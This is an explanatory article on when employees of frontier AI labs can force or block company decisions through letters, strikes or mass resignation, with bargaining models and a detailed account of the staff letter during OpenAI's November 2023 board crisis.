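# Collective action by AI lab employees: when can staff force or block a company's decision?

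## What is collective action by AI lab staff, and when is it decisive?

Collective action by AI lab staff is a coordinated attempt by several employees to change a decision their company has made. They may sign a letter together, refuse to do certain work, strike, or threaten to resign as a group. Their employers are mostly frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The central question is whether employees can stop the board or chief executive of such a company from training or releasing a system that many employees think is dangerous.

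AI lab employees have no formal power over company decisions, and no frontier lab gives them a vote on whether to release a model. They do have bargaining power, which *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes as the ability to impose losses on an opponent if the two sides fail to agree, while withstanding one's own losses. Whether that is enough to force or block a decision depends on how many employees act, what they withhold, and how much management wants the thing they object to.

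Collective action by staff interests writers on AI catastrophe because their scenarios often depend on one company decision that a few people make without the rest of the staff. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, which depend on whether a small committee keeps using a system that shows signs of misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). If employees could force such a committee to choose differently, they would be a safeguard that needs no new law.

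### Who decides, and who the staff are

A lab's board of directors has formal authority over the chief executive and the senior managers below. Anthropic's arrangements are public in unusual detail because the company sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Zinner explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of that vote. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company's stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the founders' share is voted in line with the public shareholders' vote if most of the founders cannot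 agree, and that it lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a share sale, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the founders. The stock gives them no claim on profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the arrangement as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the staff have a formal part in deciding who governs the company, which is rare. But they could use this power only by siding with the founders, and it would give them no say over a particular training run or release.

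OpenAI has a broadly similar structure. Fortune (2026) described both companies as pairing a controlling body responsible for the mission with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Daily authority at OpenAI is more concentrated than its formal structure suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed reporting by The Verge that the president, Greg Brockman, now runs operations while Sam Altman remains chief executive. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to a parent company with many other businesses to protect.

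Investors and customers have influence even without board seats. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). A lab that needs this much money has reason to care what its backers think of a delayed product. Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights over when it can draw some of its financing, though Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

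Belfield treats the American dispute over military AI as a game with three players: the government as buyer, company management and the employees. He borrows the idea of a veto player from political science, meaning an actor whose agreement is necessary before the status quo can change. He suggests that management and government at first thought they were the only players. The model is useful because it shows that staff are best placed to withhold agreement to something new, though they cannot always do so. It is much harder for them to make a company start something, or stop something that already runs without them.

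Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no equivalent public filing, because OpenAI has not yet gone public and Alphabet counts DeepMind's staff in its own total.

A headcount overstates how many employees could hold up a model, because the 5,300 include salespeople and staff who process contracts as well as the researchers and engineers whose absence would halt a training run. Employees are also very well paid. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) put the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $106,920 a month. Much pay in the industry comes as stock, so people who can afford a few months without a salary may still have a great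 deal to lose by leaving. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of hiring.

### The forms of action

Staff have seven main ways to act together. The table puts them in rough order of what they cost the person who takes part.

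| Form | What participants do | What they put at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal petition | Sign a request that only colleagues and managers see | Goodwill of their managers |
| Public letter | Put the request before the press, customers and possible recruits | Promotion, sometimes the job |
| Refusal of an assignment | Decline one project and carry on with the rest of the job | Discipline or dismissal |
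| Research strike | Withhold work that would substantially improve a product, while continuing lesser duties | Discipline or dismissal, and progress on their own research |
| Full strike | Stop all work, for a day or until the company settles | Pay, sometimes the job |
| Threat of mass resignation | Declare that they will leave together unless the company changes course | The job and any stock not yet theirs, if the company does not give way |
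| Mass resignation | Leave together | The job, that stock and, for some, a work visa |

A petition or letter takes no labour away from the company. If it works, it does so because the company is embarrassed, because managers worry that good people will stop applying, or because they learn something new about staff opinion. Signatories also see how many others agree, which may matter more for what happens later than for the current decision. Letters on their own have a mixed record. In 2018, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters opposing their companies' dealings with the US immigration and border agencies, and Belfield places that campaign among those without a clear success.

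When employees refuse an assignment, the company starts to lose work. In a research strike, a form of refusal suited to laboratories, employees can attend meetings, answer messages and fix faults while producing none of the ideas the company pays for. Managers may find the strike hard to prove, since research often produces nothing for honest reasons. This protects the strikers but also makes the protest harder to notice, so organisers have to announce it if they want the company to connect the slowdown with a demand.

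The order is only approximate, because each person's risk falls as more people take part. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. An employee who walks out with 20,000 others probably runs less risk than one of five engineers who refuse a project. According to Belfield, the walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration, which required staff to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of to court. The change covered full-time workers but not contractors, who had also walked out.

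A threat to resign belongs near the bottom of the table because anyone who makes it seriously has to be ready to quit, even though they lose nothing if the company gives way. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed such a threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman.

### How whistleblowing differs

Staff who act collectively have leverage because the company's plan requires their work. Many of them have to take part, but they don't need secret information, and they can have this leverage even if everyone already knows what the company plans. A whistleblower, by contrast, gives outsiders information that the company has kept from them. One person with one document can do this, and the pressure then comes from whoever receives the information, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature or the press.

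Collective action and whistleblowing often overlap in practice. Employees cannot organise against a project they have not heard of, and the 2018 campaign against Project Maven, Google's contract to supply AI to the US military, grew rapidly after the company's involvement became public. Lab employees have also acted as a group to make whistleblowing safer. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists open letters for stronger whistleblower protection among the actions AI staff take that other technology workers rarely attempt. Non-disclosure agreements hinder both collective action and whistleblowing by limiting what employees can say in public, even after they leave.

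The difference matters most when outsiders have no power to act. Disclosing that a lab is about to release a risky model helps only if someone who hears about it can intervene in time, whereas staff who decline to finish the model do not depend on outside intervention.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation one objects to. One can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to "change, rather than escape from" a bad state of affairs (quoted in Belfield), which he called voice. Richard Freeman and James Medoff later applied this distinction to trade unions, arguing that unions let workers raise a complaint and have the employer deal with it when they would otherwise have to quit. Letters, refusals and strikes are forms of voice, while a mass resignation is exit. Threatening to resign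 en masse is also voice, but it gives staff leverage only because they could leave, and they lose that leverage once they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a release is worth $1 billion to a company and that losing the team behind it would cost $4 billion. Managers who think only of money should cancel the release if they believe it has more than a one in four chance of causing a walkout, because the expected loss is then larger than the gain. If the team has already left, the $4 billion is lost either way, so cancelling the release saves nothing and the people who objected have nothing further to withhold. They can keep some leverage by offering to come back on stated terms, but only while their posts are open and no rival has hired them.

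Resignations also leave fewer people willing to sign the next petition, because those who object most strongly tend to go first. This matters in AI, where individual resignations seem to be common. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5 per cent of technology workers in general. When people leave one at a time, months apart, their employer has little reason to change course. The Brookings commentary emphasises the power of AI talent but concedes that others take the leavers' places, "often with similar ideas".

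Staff who quit can also put pressure on their former employer by starting a competitor. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and the same commentary counts the pressure from such start-ups as a form of influence. That may be right, but founding Anthropic also added another company to the race that some of those who left were worried about.

### Four tests of a decisive action

Staff pressure is decisive when the company would have chosen differently without it. A protest followed by a change of policy is weak evidence of that, since the company may have had other reasons. Four questions help to sort the cases:

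1. Did the decision change?
2. Would it have changed without the staff?
3. Did the change last?
4. Did the activity stop, or did another company take it over?

It can be hard to establish even whether a decision changed. In April 2018 some 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons. Belfield includes the episode among the AI community's efforts against such weapons, and the boycott may well have succeeded. But KAIST's statement is equally consistent with the university having dropped a plan to develop them and with its never having had one.

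The hardest question is what the company would have done without the protest, because nobody can observe that. The indirect evidence includes what managers had said before the staff acted, whether customers, investors or the press were pushing for the same decision, and whether the company gave up something valuable or something it was about to lose anyway. The clearest sign of staff power is a major concession that the company makes soon after a credible threat and against its declared intentions.

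Durability needs a separate test because a company can yield while its staff are angry, then revive the plan once the organisers have left. It can also give up one project and start another that staff oppose. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract. In August its employees learned of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and had to organise again. Two of them called this way of restraining an employer "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes.

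The last question concerns the rest of the industry. Employees who object to being complicit may be satisfied once their own company withdraws, but those who fear the system itself gain much less if a competitor releases something equally dangerous a few months later. They may still have delayed the danger, which can be useful if somebody uses the time to fix the fault or pass a law. Preventing the outcome altogether usually requires action by staff at more than one company.

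All four questions apply only to open conflicts, so they miss cases where managers expect a revolt and drop a plan before anyone else hears of it. A powerful workforce may therefore have few open conflicts.

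## How does withholding work put pressure on an AI company?

Staff who withhold their work can delay research and products, drive skilled people to a rival, and damage the company's reputation and recruitment. A company has reason to give way when it expects to lose more from this than from doing what the staff ask. Managers who drop a plan because they expect a revolt have guessed at these losses in advance.

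### What the company stands to lose

When researchers stop work, the models that a company already sells keep running, so most of its revenue continues, but work on the next model suffers. Customers compare models and switch between them, so falling behind hurts a lab's revenue quite soon. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz treats even that as a disappointment, which he links to a period when the company's models compared poorly with its rivals'. There was no strike then, but one that delayed a release would put a lab in much the same position.

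People who leave for a competitor also take knowledge with them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much labs value that knowledge. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence about Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative because it might speed up other developers. Employees who change jobs may not hand over confidential documents, but they remember which experiments worked and which took months and failed. Their departure slows their old employer and speeds up a rival, which makes the threat to leave more painful to managers. But staff who fear the technology itself may not want to carry it out.

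The harm to recruitment is harder to estimate. In 2014, DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google after turning down a Facebook offer worth twice as much to them. They refused Facebook's offer because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, recounts the episode and adds that the board Google agreed to met only once. Some people with the field's rarest skills will evidently give up a great deal of money over how an employer behaves, at least when they are choosing where to work. Anthropic also warns investors about reputation, listing that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the business risks in its share prospectus, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

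### The bargaining condition

A company that weighs only costs should concede when

p × d × V + R > C

Here p is the chance that staff carry out their threat, d is the delay in months if they do, and V is the value of a month. R is the other damage from refusing, such as bad press, lost applicants and staff leaving for rivals. R is not multiplied by p because a public quarrel can do this damage even if no strike follows. C is the cost of conceding.

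V is the profit a company loses for each month that its next model is late, including profit from customers who move elsewhere in the meantime. It is smaller than a month's revenue. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, but it would have earned most of that with its researchers on strike, and its adjusted operating margin was only 11 per cent.

Suppose that 200 researchers threaten a research strike (all the numbers here are invented). Managers think there is an even chance that the researchers mean it (p = 0.5) and expect a strike to delay the next model by three months (d = 3). Each month of delay costs $400 million, and the other damage comes to $100 million. The expected cost of refusing is therefore 0.5 × 3 × $400 million + $100 million = $700 million. The table compares this cost with three possible demands.

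| Demand | Cost of conceding | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop a small contract | $200 million | $700 million | Concede |
| Hold back the next model for one month | $400 million | $700 million | Concede |
| Halt the main training programme for two years | $9.6 billion | $700 million | Refuse |

The threat that easily wins the contract is far too weak to stop the training programme, and making it more credible does not help much. Even if managers were certain that the strike would happen, refusing would cost them $1.3 billion, less than a seventh of the cost of a two-year halt.

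The gap would remain with other numbers, because a halt of h months costs the company roughly h × V, the value of the same months of progress that a strike would take away. V is then on both sides of the inequality, and if R is small, V cancels out, leaving p × d > h. Staff can win a halt only if managers expect the strike to delay the work for longer than the halt would. The loss from dropping a small contract does not depend on V in this way. As frontier models become more valuable, researchers therefore gain power over their employer's side projects but almost none over whether it builds the models.

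Lovely reaches a similar view without using algebra. He thinks staff can strongly influence whether their company takes a Pentagon contract, but he does not expect them to stop it from pursuing the automation of human work, which is what the companies most want to do.

The inequality leaves out some important factors. Managers may refuse a demand that would cost little because they expect another to follow, which in effect raises C. The chance p may also fall as the demand grows, since many researchers joined to train frontier models and own shares whose value depends on them. But staff can lower C by persuasion. If researchers convince a chief executive that a model is likely to cause a disaster, halting it no longer looks like a $9.6 billion loss. A strike threat and a good argument are most likely to succeed together when the demand is for a short pause with a definite purpose, such as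 a month of further testing.

### Belfield's five factors, six years on

In a 2020 paper, Haydn Belfield examined why AI staff had won several disputes and whether they would keep winning. He used five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's study of the relative power of employers and unions: the company's product, the structure of bargaining, the technology of production, general economic conditions, and employees' commitment to acting together. He judged that the structure of bargaining favoured employers and the other four factors broadly favoured staff.

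Belfield argued that technology companies cannot stockpile their services before a strike as a factory can stockpile goods, because the services need constant maintenance. He also thought that companies which sell to the public, such as Google, are more exposed to public anger than companies which depend on fewer, larger clients, such as Palantir. Both points are weaker now. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that businesses provide 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year. That makes Anthropic more like Palantir than Google, though large clients can also leave if the models fall behind. Labs can also stockpile to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's next internal model is already ahead of GPT-6.2, its newest public one, on a measure of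 how well a model predicts text. A company with a stronger model in reserve could release it during a strike if enough staff stayed to test it and keep it running.

Belfield used "the structure of bargaining" to mean the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements, and he expected little change. The main development since then came in spring 2026, when Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, which Lovely describes as a first for a frontier AI company. A vote to join a union does not by itself oblige an employer to negotiate, so the structure of bargaining still favours management.

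On production technology, Belfield argued that labs need highly skilled people, struggle to replace them and cannot keep going with only a few staff. He thought this might change if companies moved from research towards applying known methods. He did not discuss AI systems doing the research themselves, which has become the more serious threat to staff power. METR's assessment suggests that this automation is already well under way at Anthropic.

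The main question about general economic conditions was whether the supply of AI specialists would catch up with demand. Belfield expected supply to grow because governments were paying for more doctoral places and enrolments were rising. Students who started a doctorate when he wrote have had time to finish it, even in the United States, where he put the usual length at six years. He also warned that demand might grow just as fast, and pay since then suggests that it grew faster. A newspaper report he cites said that specialists with little or no experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock in 2018. Kabir's monthly figure for Anthropic in 2026 works out at about $1.28 million a year for the average employee, including many who are not researchers. That figure is the employer's total cost, which is not quite the same as pay, but this cannot explain such a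 large difference.

The evidence is most mixed on commitment. Belfield worried that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less loyalty to one another, though he thought university courses in AI ethics could have the opposite effect. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The number of signatories across two rival companies suggests that some loyalty among staff has survived the industry's growth. But those at Google were a small part of its workforce, and signing a letter is a much weaker test of commitment than giving up pay.

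Belfield forecast that the supply of talent and the cohesion of the AI community would determine whether its activism kept succeeding. He was right that both would matter, but pay rose enormously and staff still lost disputes, including one over classified military work at Google in 2026. A company may pay highly because it badly wants to keep its researchers, even if its managers doubt that many will leave over one contract. In the inequality, scarcity raises d, but a long delay matters little when p is close to zero.

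### Do employees hold a veto?

Belfield's veto-player model of the dispute over military AI draws on the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more internally united. The dispute had only three players, but the employees' position was far from those of government and management, and the employees were fairly united, so Belfield thought they could keep resisting. He acknowledged that the ethics principles then under discussion at the US Department of Defense might bring Silicon Valley and the Pentagon closer together.

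The theory fits a legislature better than an AI company, because a parliament needs a majority to pass a law, while a company needs only enough willing people to do the job. If a contract takes forty engineers and 3,000 employees object to it, management can still go ahead if it finds forty willing engineers among the other staff or hires them. Objectors can block a project only if they include nearly everyone who can do some necessary part of the work. That condition is hard to meet for a contract that relies on ordinary software skills, but much easier for a frontier training run, because few people know how to design one.

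### How few people can extend a frontier model?

Estimates of the number of AI specialists depend on who counts as one. Those Belfield collected in 2020 ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. In 2019, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", and that this gave individual researchers a lot of power.

The group able to improve the best models is far smaller. A Brookings commentary published early in 2025 reports an accomplished but unnamed AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and acknowledges that the number had since grown. Its reasons for the scarcity are more useful than the number. The work needs years of scientific training and practical experience of running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, which hardly anyone can get outside a handful of companies. By contrast, thousands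 of people could fill most jobs at an ordinary technology company.

Pay is a better guide to how concentrated the scarcity is. The commentary puts packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. By May 2026, Lovely was writing of packages worth a billion dollars, presumably spread over several years and offered to very few people. Companies pay one person hundreds of times the average only when they believe others cannot do the same work. This pay also reflects more than skill, since hiring a famous researcher keeps that person away from competitors and attracts others who want to work with them.

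### Fifty key people or five hundred others

A rough calculation shows what concentration does to a walkout. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If everyone at a company of 5,300, about the size of Anthropic, did research and contributed equally, losing 500 people would reduce labour by 9.4 per cent and slow progress by about 5 per cent. Losing 50 would slow progress by only half of one per cent. But if those 50 supplied half of the company's effective research labour, their departure would slow progress by 32 per cent, about six times the effect of losing 500 average colleagues. Losing 50 people slows progress more than losing 500 others whenever each of the 50 contributes more than ten times as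 much, and the spread of pay suggests that companies believe some people do.

In a famous Silicon Valley example of a small group having a large effect, eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. The Brookings commentary treats their departure as the start of the tradition that AI researchers now follow.

But a company can buy off fifty people more easily than five hundred. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A company facing fifty resignations can make each person a private offer, and it doesn't need everyone to accept. If a dozen people who understand the training system stay, the others' departure may cause little delay. Five hundred people are harder to approach one by one, and newspapers and future applicants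 are more likely to hear about a dispute of that size, which raises R.

The effect of a walkout also depends on which staff take part. A lab can keep training models without its salespeople and administrators. Losing the engineers who keep the service running for paying customers can reduce that month's revenue, whereas the loss of star researchers shows up only when the next model is late. A walkout by fifty key researchers would probably do more damage to a frontier programme than one by five hundred other employees chosen at random. The researchers would still benefit from those colleagues' support, because managers would ask them to take over the work.

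### Does computing power set the pace instead?

One objection is that withholding work may have little effect because chips, rather than people, limit how fast a lab can move. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, while its staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter. Some safety proposals rest on the same idea. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies may spend on improving their models, and they regard work that uses little of it as negligible. If they are right, a strike by researchers might slow a lab less than a delayed shipment of chips would.

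The best evidence against the objection comes from inside Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the company's chief science officer attributed its efficient training to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Outsiders had generally assumed it used more. People devise algorithms, with growing help from AI, which suggests that the staff a lab would lose in a strike have been responsible for much of its progress.

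Comparisons between individual models support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet that performed almost identically in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training and the move to models that reason at length. Those later stages also use chips, sometimes a great many, but people had to work out how to use them.

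This evidence has limits. Kaplan's claim covers most of the year's Claude models, but the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Some algorithmic gains also depend on computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that discovered the technique and then bought more chips might credit its researchers with a gain that was partly due to the chips. Davidson thinks this error is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time.

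A more serious problem is that researchers need chips to find good algorithms. They try many ideas that fail, and Kaplan's figures for finished models do not include those experiments. Tadepalli argues that growth in computing power for research explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of either researchers or chips limits how much a company can gain from the other.

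A strike puts more pressure on an AI company when computing power cannot easily replace research labour. In Greenblatt's model, a lab that lost half its research labour would need about 2.3 times as much research computing power to maintain its pace. It could not build the data centres for that during a strike of a few months, although it could move some chips over from serving customers and lose the revenue. The figure depends on an equation that nobody has tested in a walkout, and computing power would replace staff more easily if AI systems could do their work.

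Heavy spending on chips can strengthen the staff's position. A company that has signed contracts for computing power must pay for it even when no one has a useful experiment to run, so each idle month costs more than it would at a company with few fixed costs. The company can recover part of the money by selling the spare capacity, but this would help its customers, and possibly its competitors, while its own research stood still.

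## Did the staff letter decide the OpenAI crisis of November 2023?

The best-known threat of mass resignation at a frontier lab came on 20 November 2023, when 747 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees told the board in a letter that they might leave for Microsoft. Three days earlier the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff wanted him back. Within two days of the letter, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

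The letter was probably necessary for this result, because the directors had already turned down the investors and the company's own executives. But it was not enough by itself, since the staff's threat to quit depended on Microsoft's offer of jobs, and the investors were pressing for the same outcome.

### The board's power and its duty

When the crisis began, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Fortune (2023) traced this arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. Investors could buy into a new partnership, but they and the employees had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first". The directors' duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits all of humanity ranked above the company's commercial success and even its survival.

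The board could dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four votes now made a majority. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

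Investors had no formal way to stop the four directors. The venture capital firms that owned OpenAI shares had no board seats and no control over the organisation, according to another Fortune (2023) article. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion, had no vote either. The directors would have won if legal authority settled such disputes.

### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had been fired. The board publicly gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". The directors also removed Brockman from the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the plan moments before the board carried it out. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

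Investors and executives spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Journalists reported that day that the board had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but a deadline passed without a deal. The directors were also discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. He said the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

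Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. That night the directors rejected him and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and that other OpenAI employees could join them.

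The staff letter appeared on Monday. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Shear promised to investigate the dismissal, but this did not slow the signing. By the end of the day nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed, and the board still had not given way. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) cites a person with direct knowledge of the talks who described the directors as prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

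The two sides reached a deal during the night of Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct, which the departing directors had made a condition of leaving.

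### What the staff signed

The signatories accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" by the way they removed Altman and Brockman. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter's account of the weekend's talks, in which senior managers asked the directors to resign in favour of a qualified board. The directors instead replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. The signatories also objected that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

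The signatories demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, that every current director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. For the new seats they suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the threat. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board complied. They named no date, and "may" left each of them free to stay.

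The number of signatures rose very fast. Late on Monday morning, New York time, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported more than 500 out of about 700 employees. The Decoder (2023) relayed a count of about 650 out of 770 from Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, and later raised it to 730. By mid-afternoon more than 95 per cent had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times.

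Sutskever's and Murati's signatures mattered far more than the others. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it himself, but he then apologised in public and signed the letter, which demanded his own resignation from the board. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Once Sutskever changed sides, only three directors still defended the decision, and neither of the senior managers who had helped build the case would support it.

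### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft had assured the staff that it had a job for every one of them, so they would not have had to find work separately, as people who resign together usually do. The research team could have stayed together under the same chief executive, at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing hardware. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned. According to Fortune (2023), he extended the offer to employees on US work visas. Resigning without a new job would have put their right to stay in the country at risk.

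The executives' signatures also made OpenAI seem unlikely to survive a walkout. In an ordinary strike, managers stay and keep the company running with the remaining staff. At OpenAI, the chief executive had arrived the night before, and most of the people he would have needed to run the company had signed the letter.

A pending share sale gave employees a large personal stake in the result. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a group that had offered to buy employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive had invested at a valuation of $29 billion earlier that year (Beltran, 2023, *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*), so the shares had roughly tripled in value within months. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent any money. Best of AI, a site that summarises technology news, puts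 the sale at up to $1 billion. If employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but other shareholders could sell too, so the true average was probably lower.

Thrive put the purchase on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. On the Monday, Shontell judged that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. This changed what an employee would lose by resigning. Staff who resign normally give up shares that their colleagues keep, but at OpenAI the sale would collapse if Altman did not return, whether or not any one employee left. After he came back, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was going ahead.

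The board also had very little time. Rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and more than 100 of its customers had contacted Anthropic. Each day of delay reduced the value of the company the directors were trying to keep, even if no signatory ever left.

Some signatories did not want to go to Microsoft. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* (Sohail) summarises Business Insider interviews, published a few weeks later, in which current and former employees called the threat to move there a bluff. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for lost shares. A standard package at OpenAI included $2 million in equity over four years. Hundreds of Microsoft staff were reportedly furious about the promise, because the company had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen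 salaries.

The threat to leave could work even if most signatories were bluffing. If only one in three had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, almost a third of its staff, and many of the rest might have followed once they saw the company failing. The directors could find out who was serious only by refusing the letter's demands, and a mistake would have been almost impossible to reverse.

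### Pressure to sign

The staff agreed less strongly than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Colleagues called and messaged employees who hesitated, imploring them to sign, and some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to do so. One interviewee did not think Altman was the best chief executive, but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was not a neutral witness, since she had lost her board seat in the dispute, but her account is consistent with what the employees said.

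This pressure grew as more people signed. An employee who had not signed when the letter had 100 signatures was one of several hundred, but by 747 signatures, anyone with the letter and a staff list could identify the 23 who had not signed. By then, Altman also looked likely to return as their boss. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than the last hundred. There may be more, unpublished accounts of reluctance, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged former employees from criticising the company.

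Sutskever was under more personal pressure. Staff urged him all weekend to change his position, and Brockman's wife, Anna, whose wedding he had conducted, pleaded with him at the office. He gave a different reason for signing when he testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. According to Fortune (2026), he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had earlier testified that he was not worried about losing his shares.

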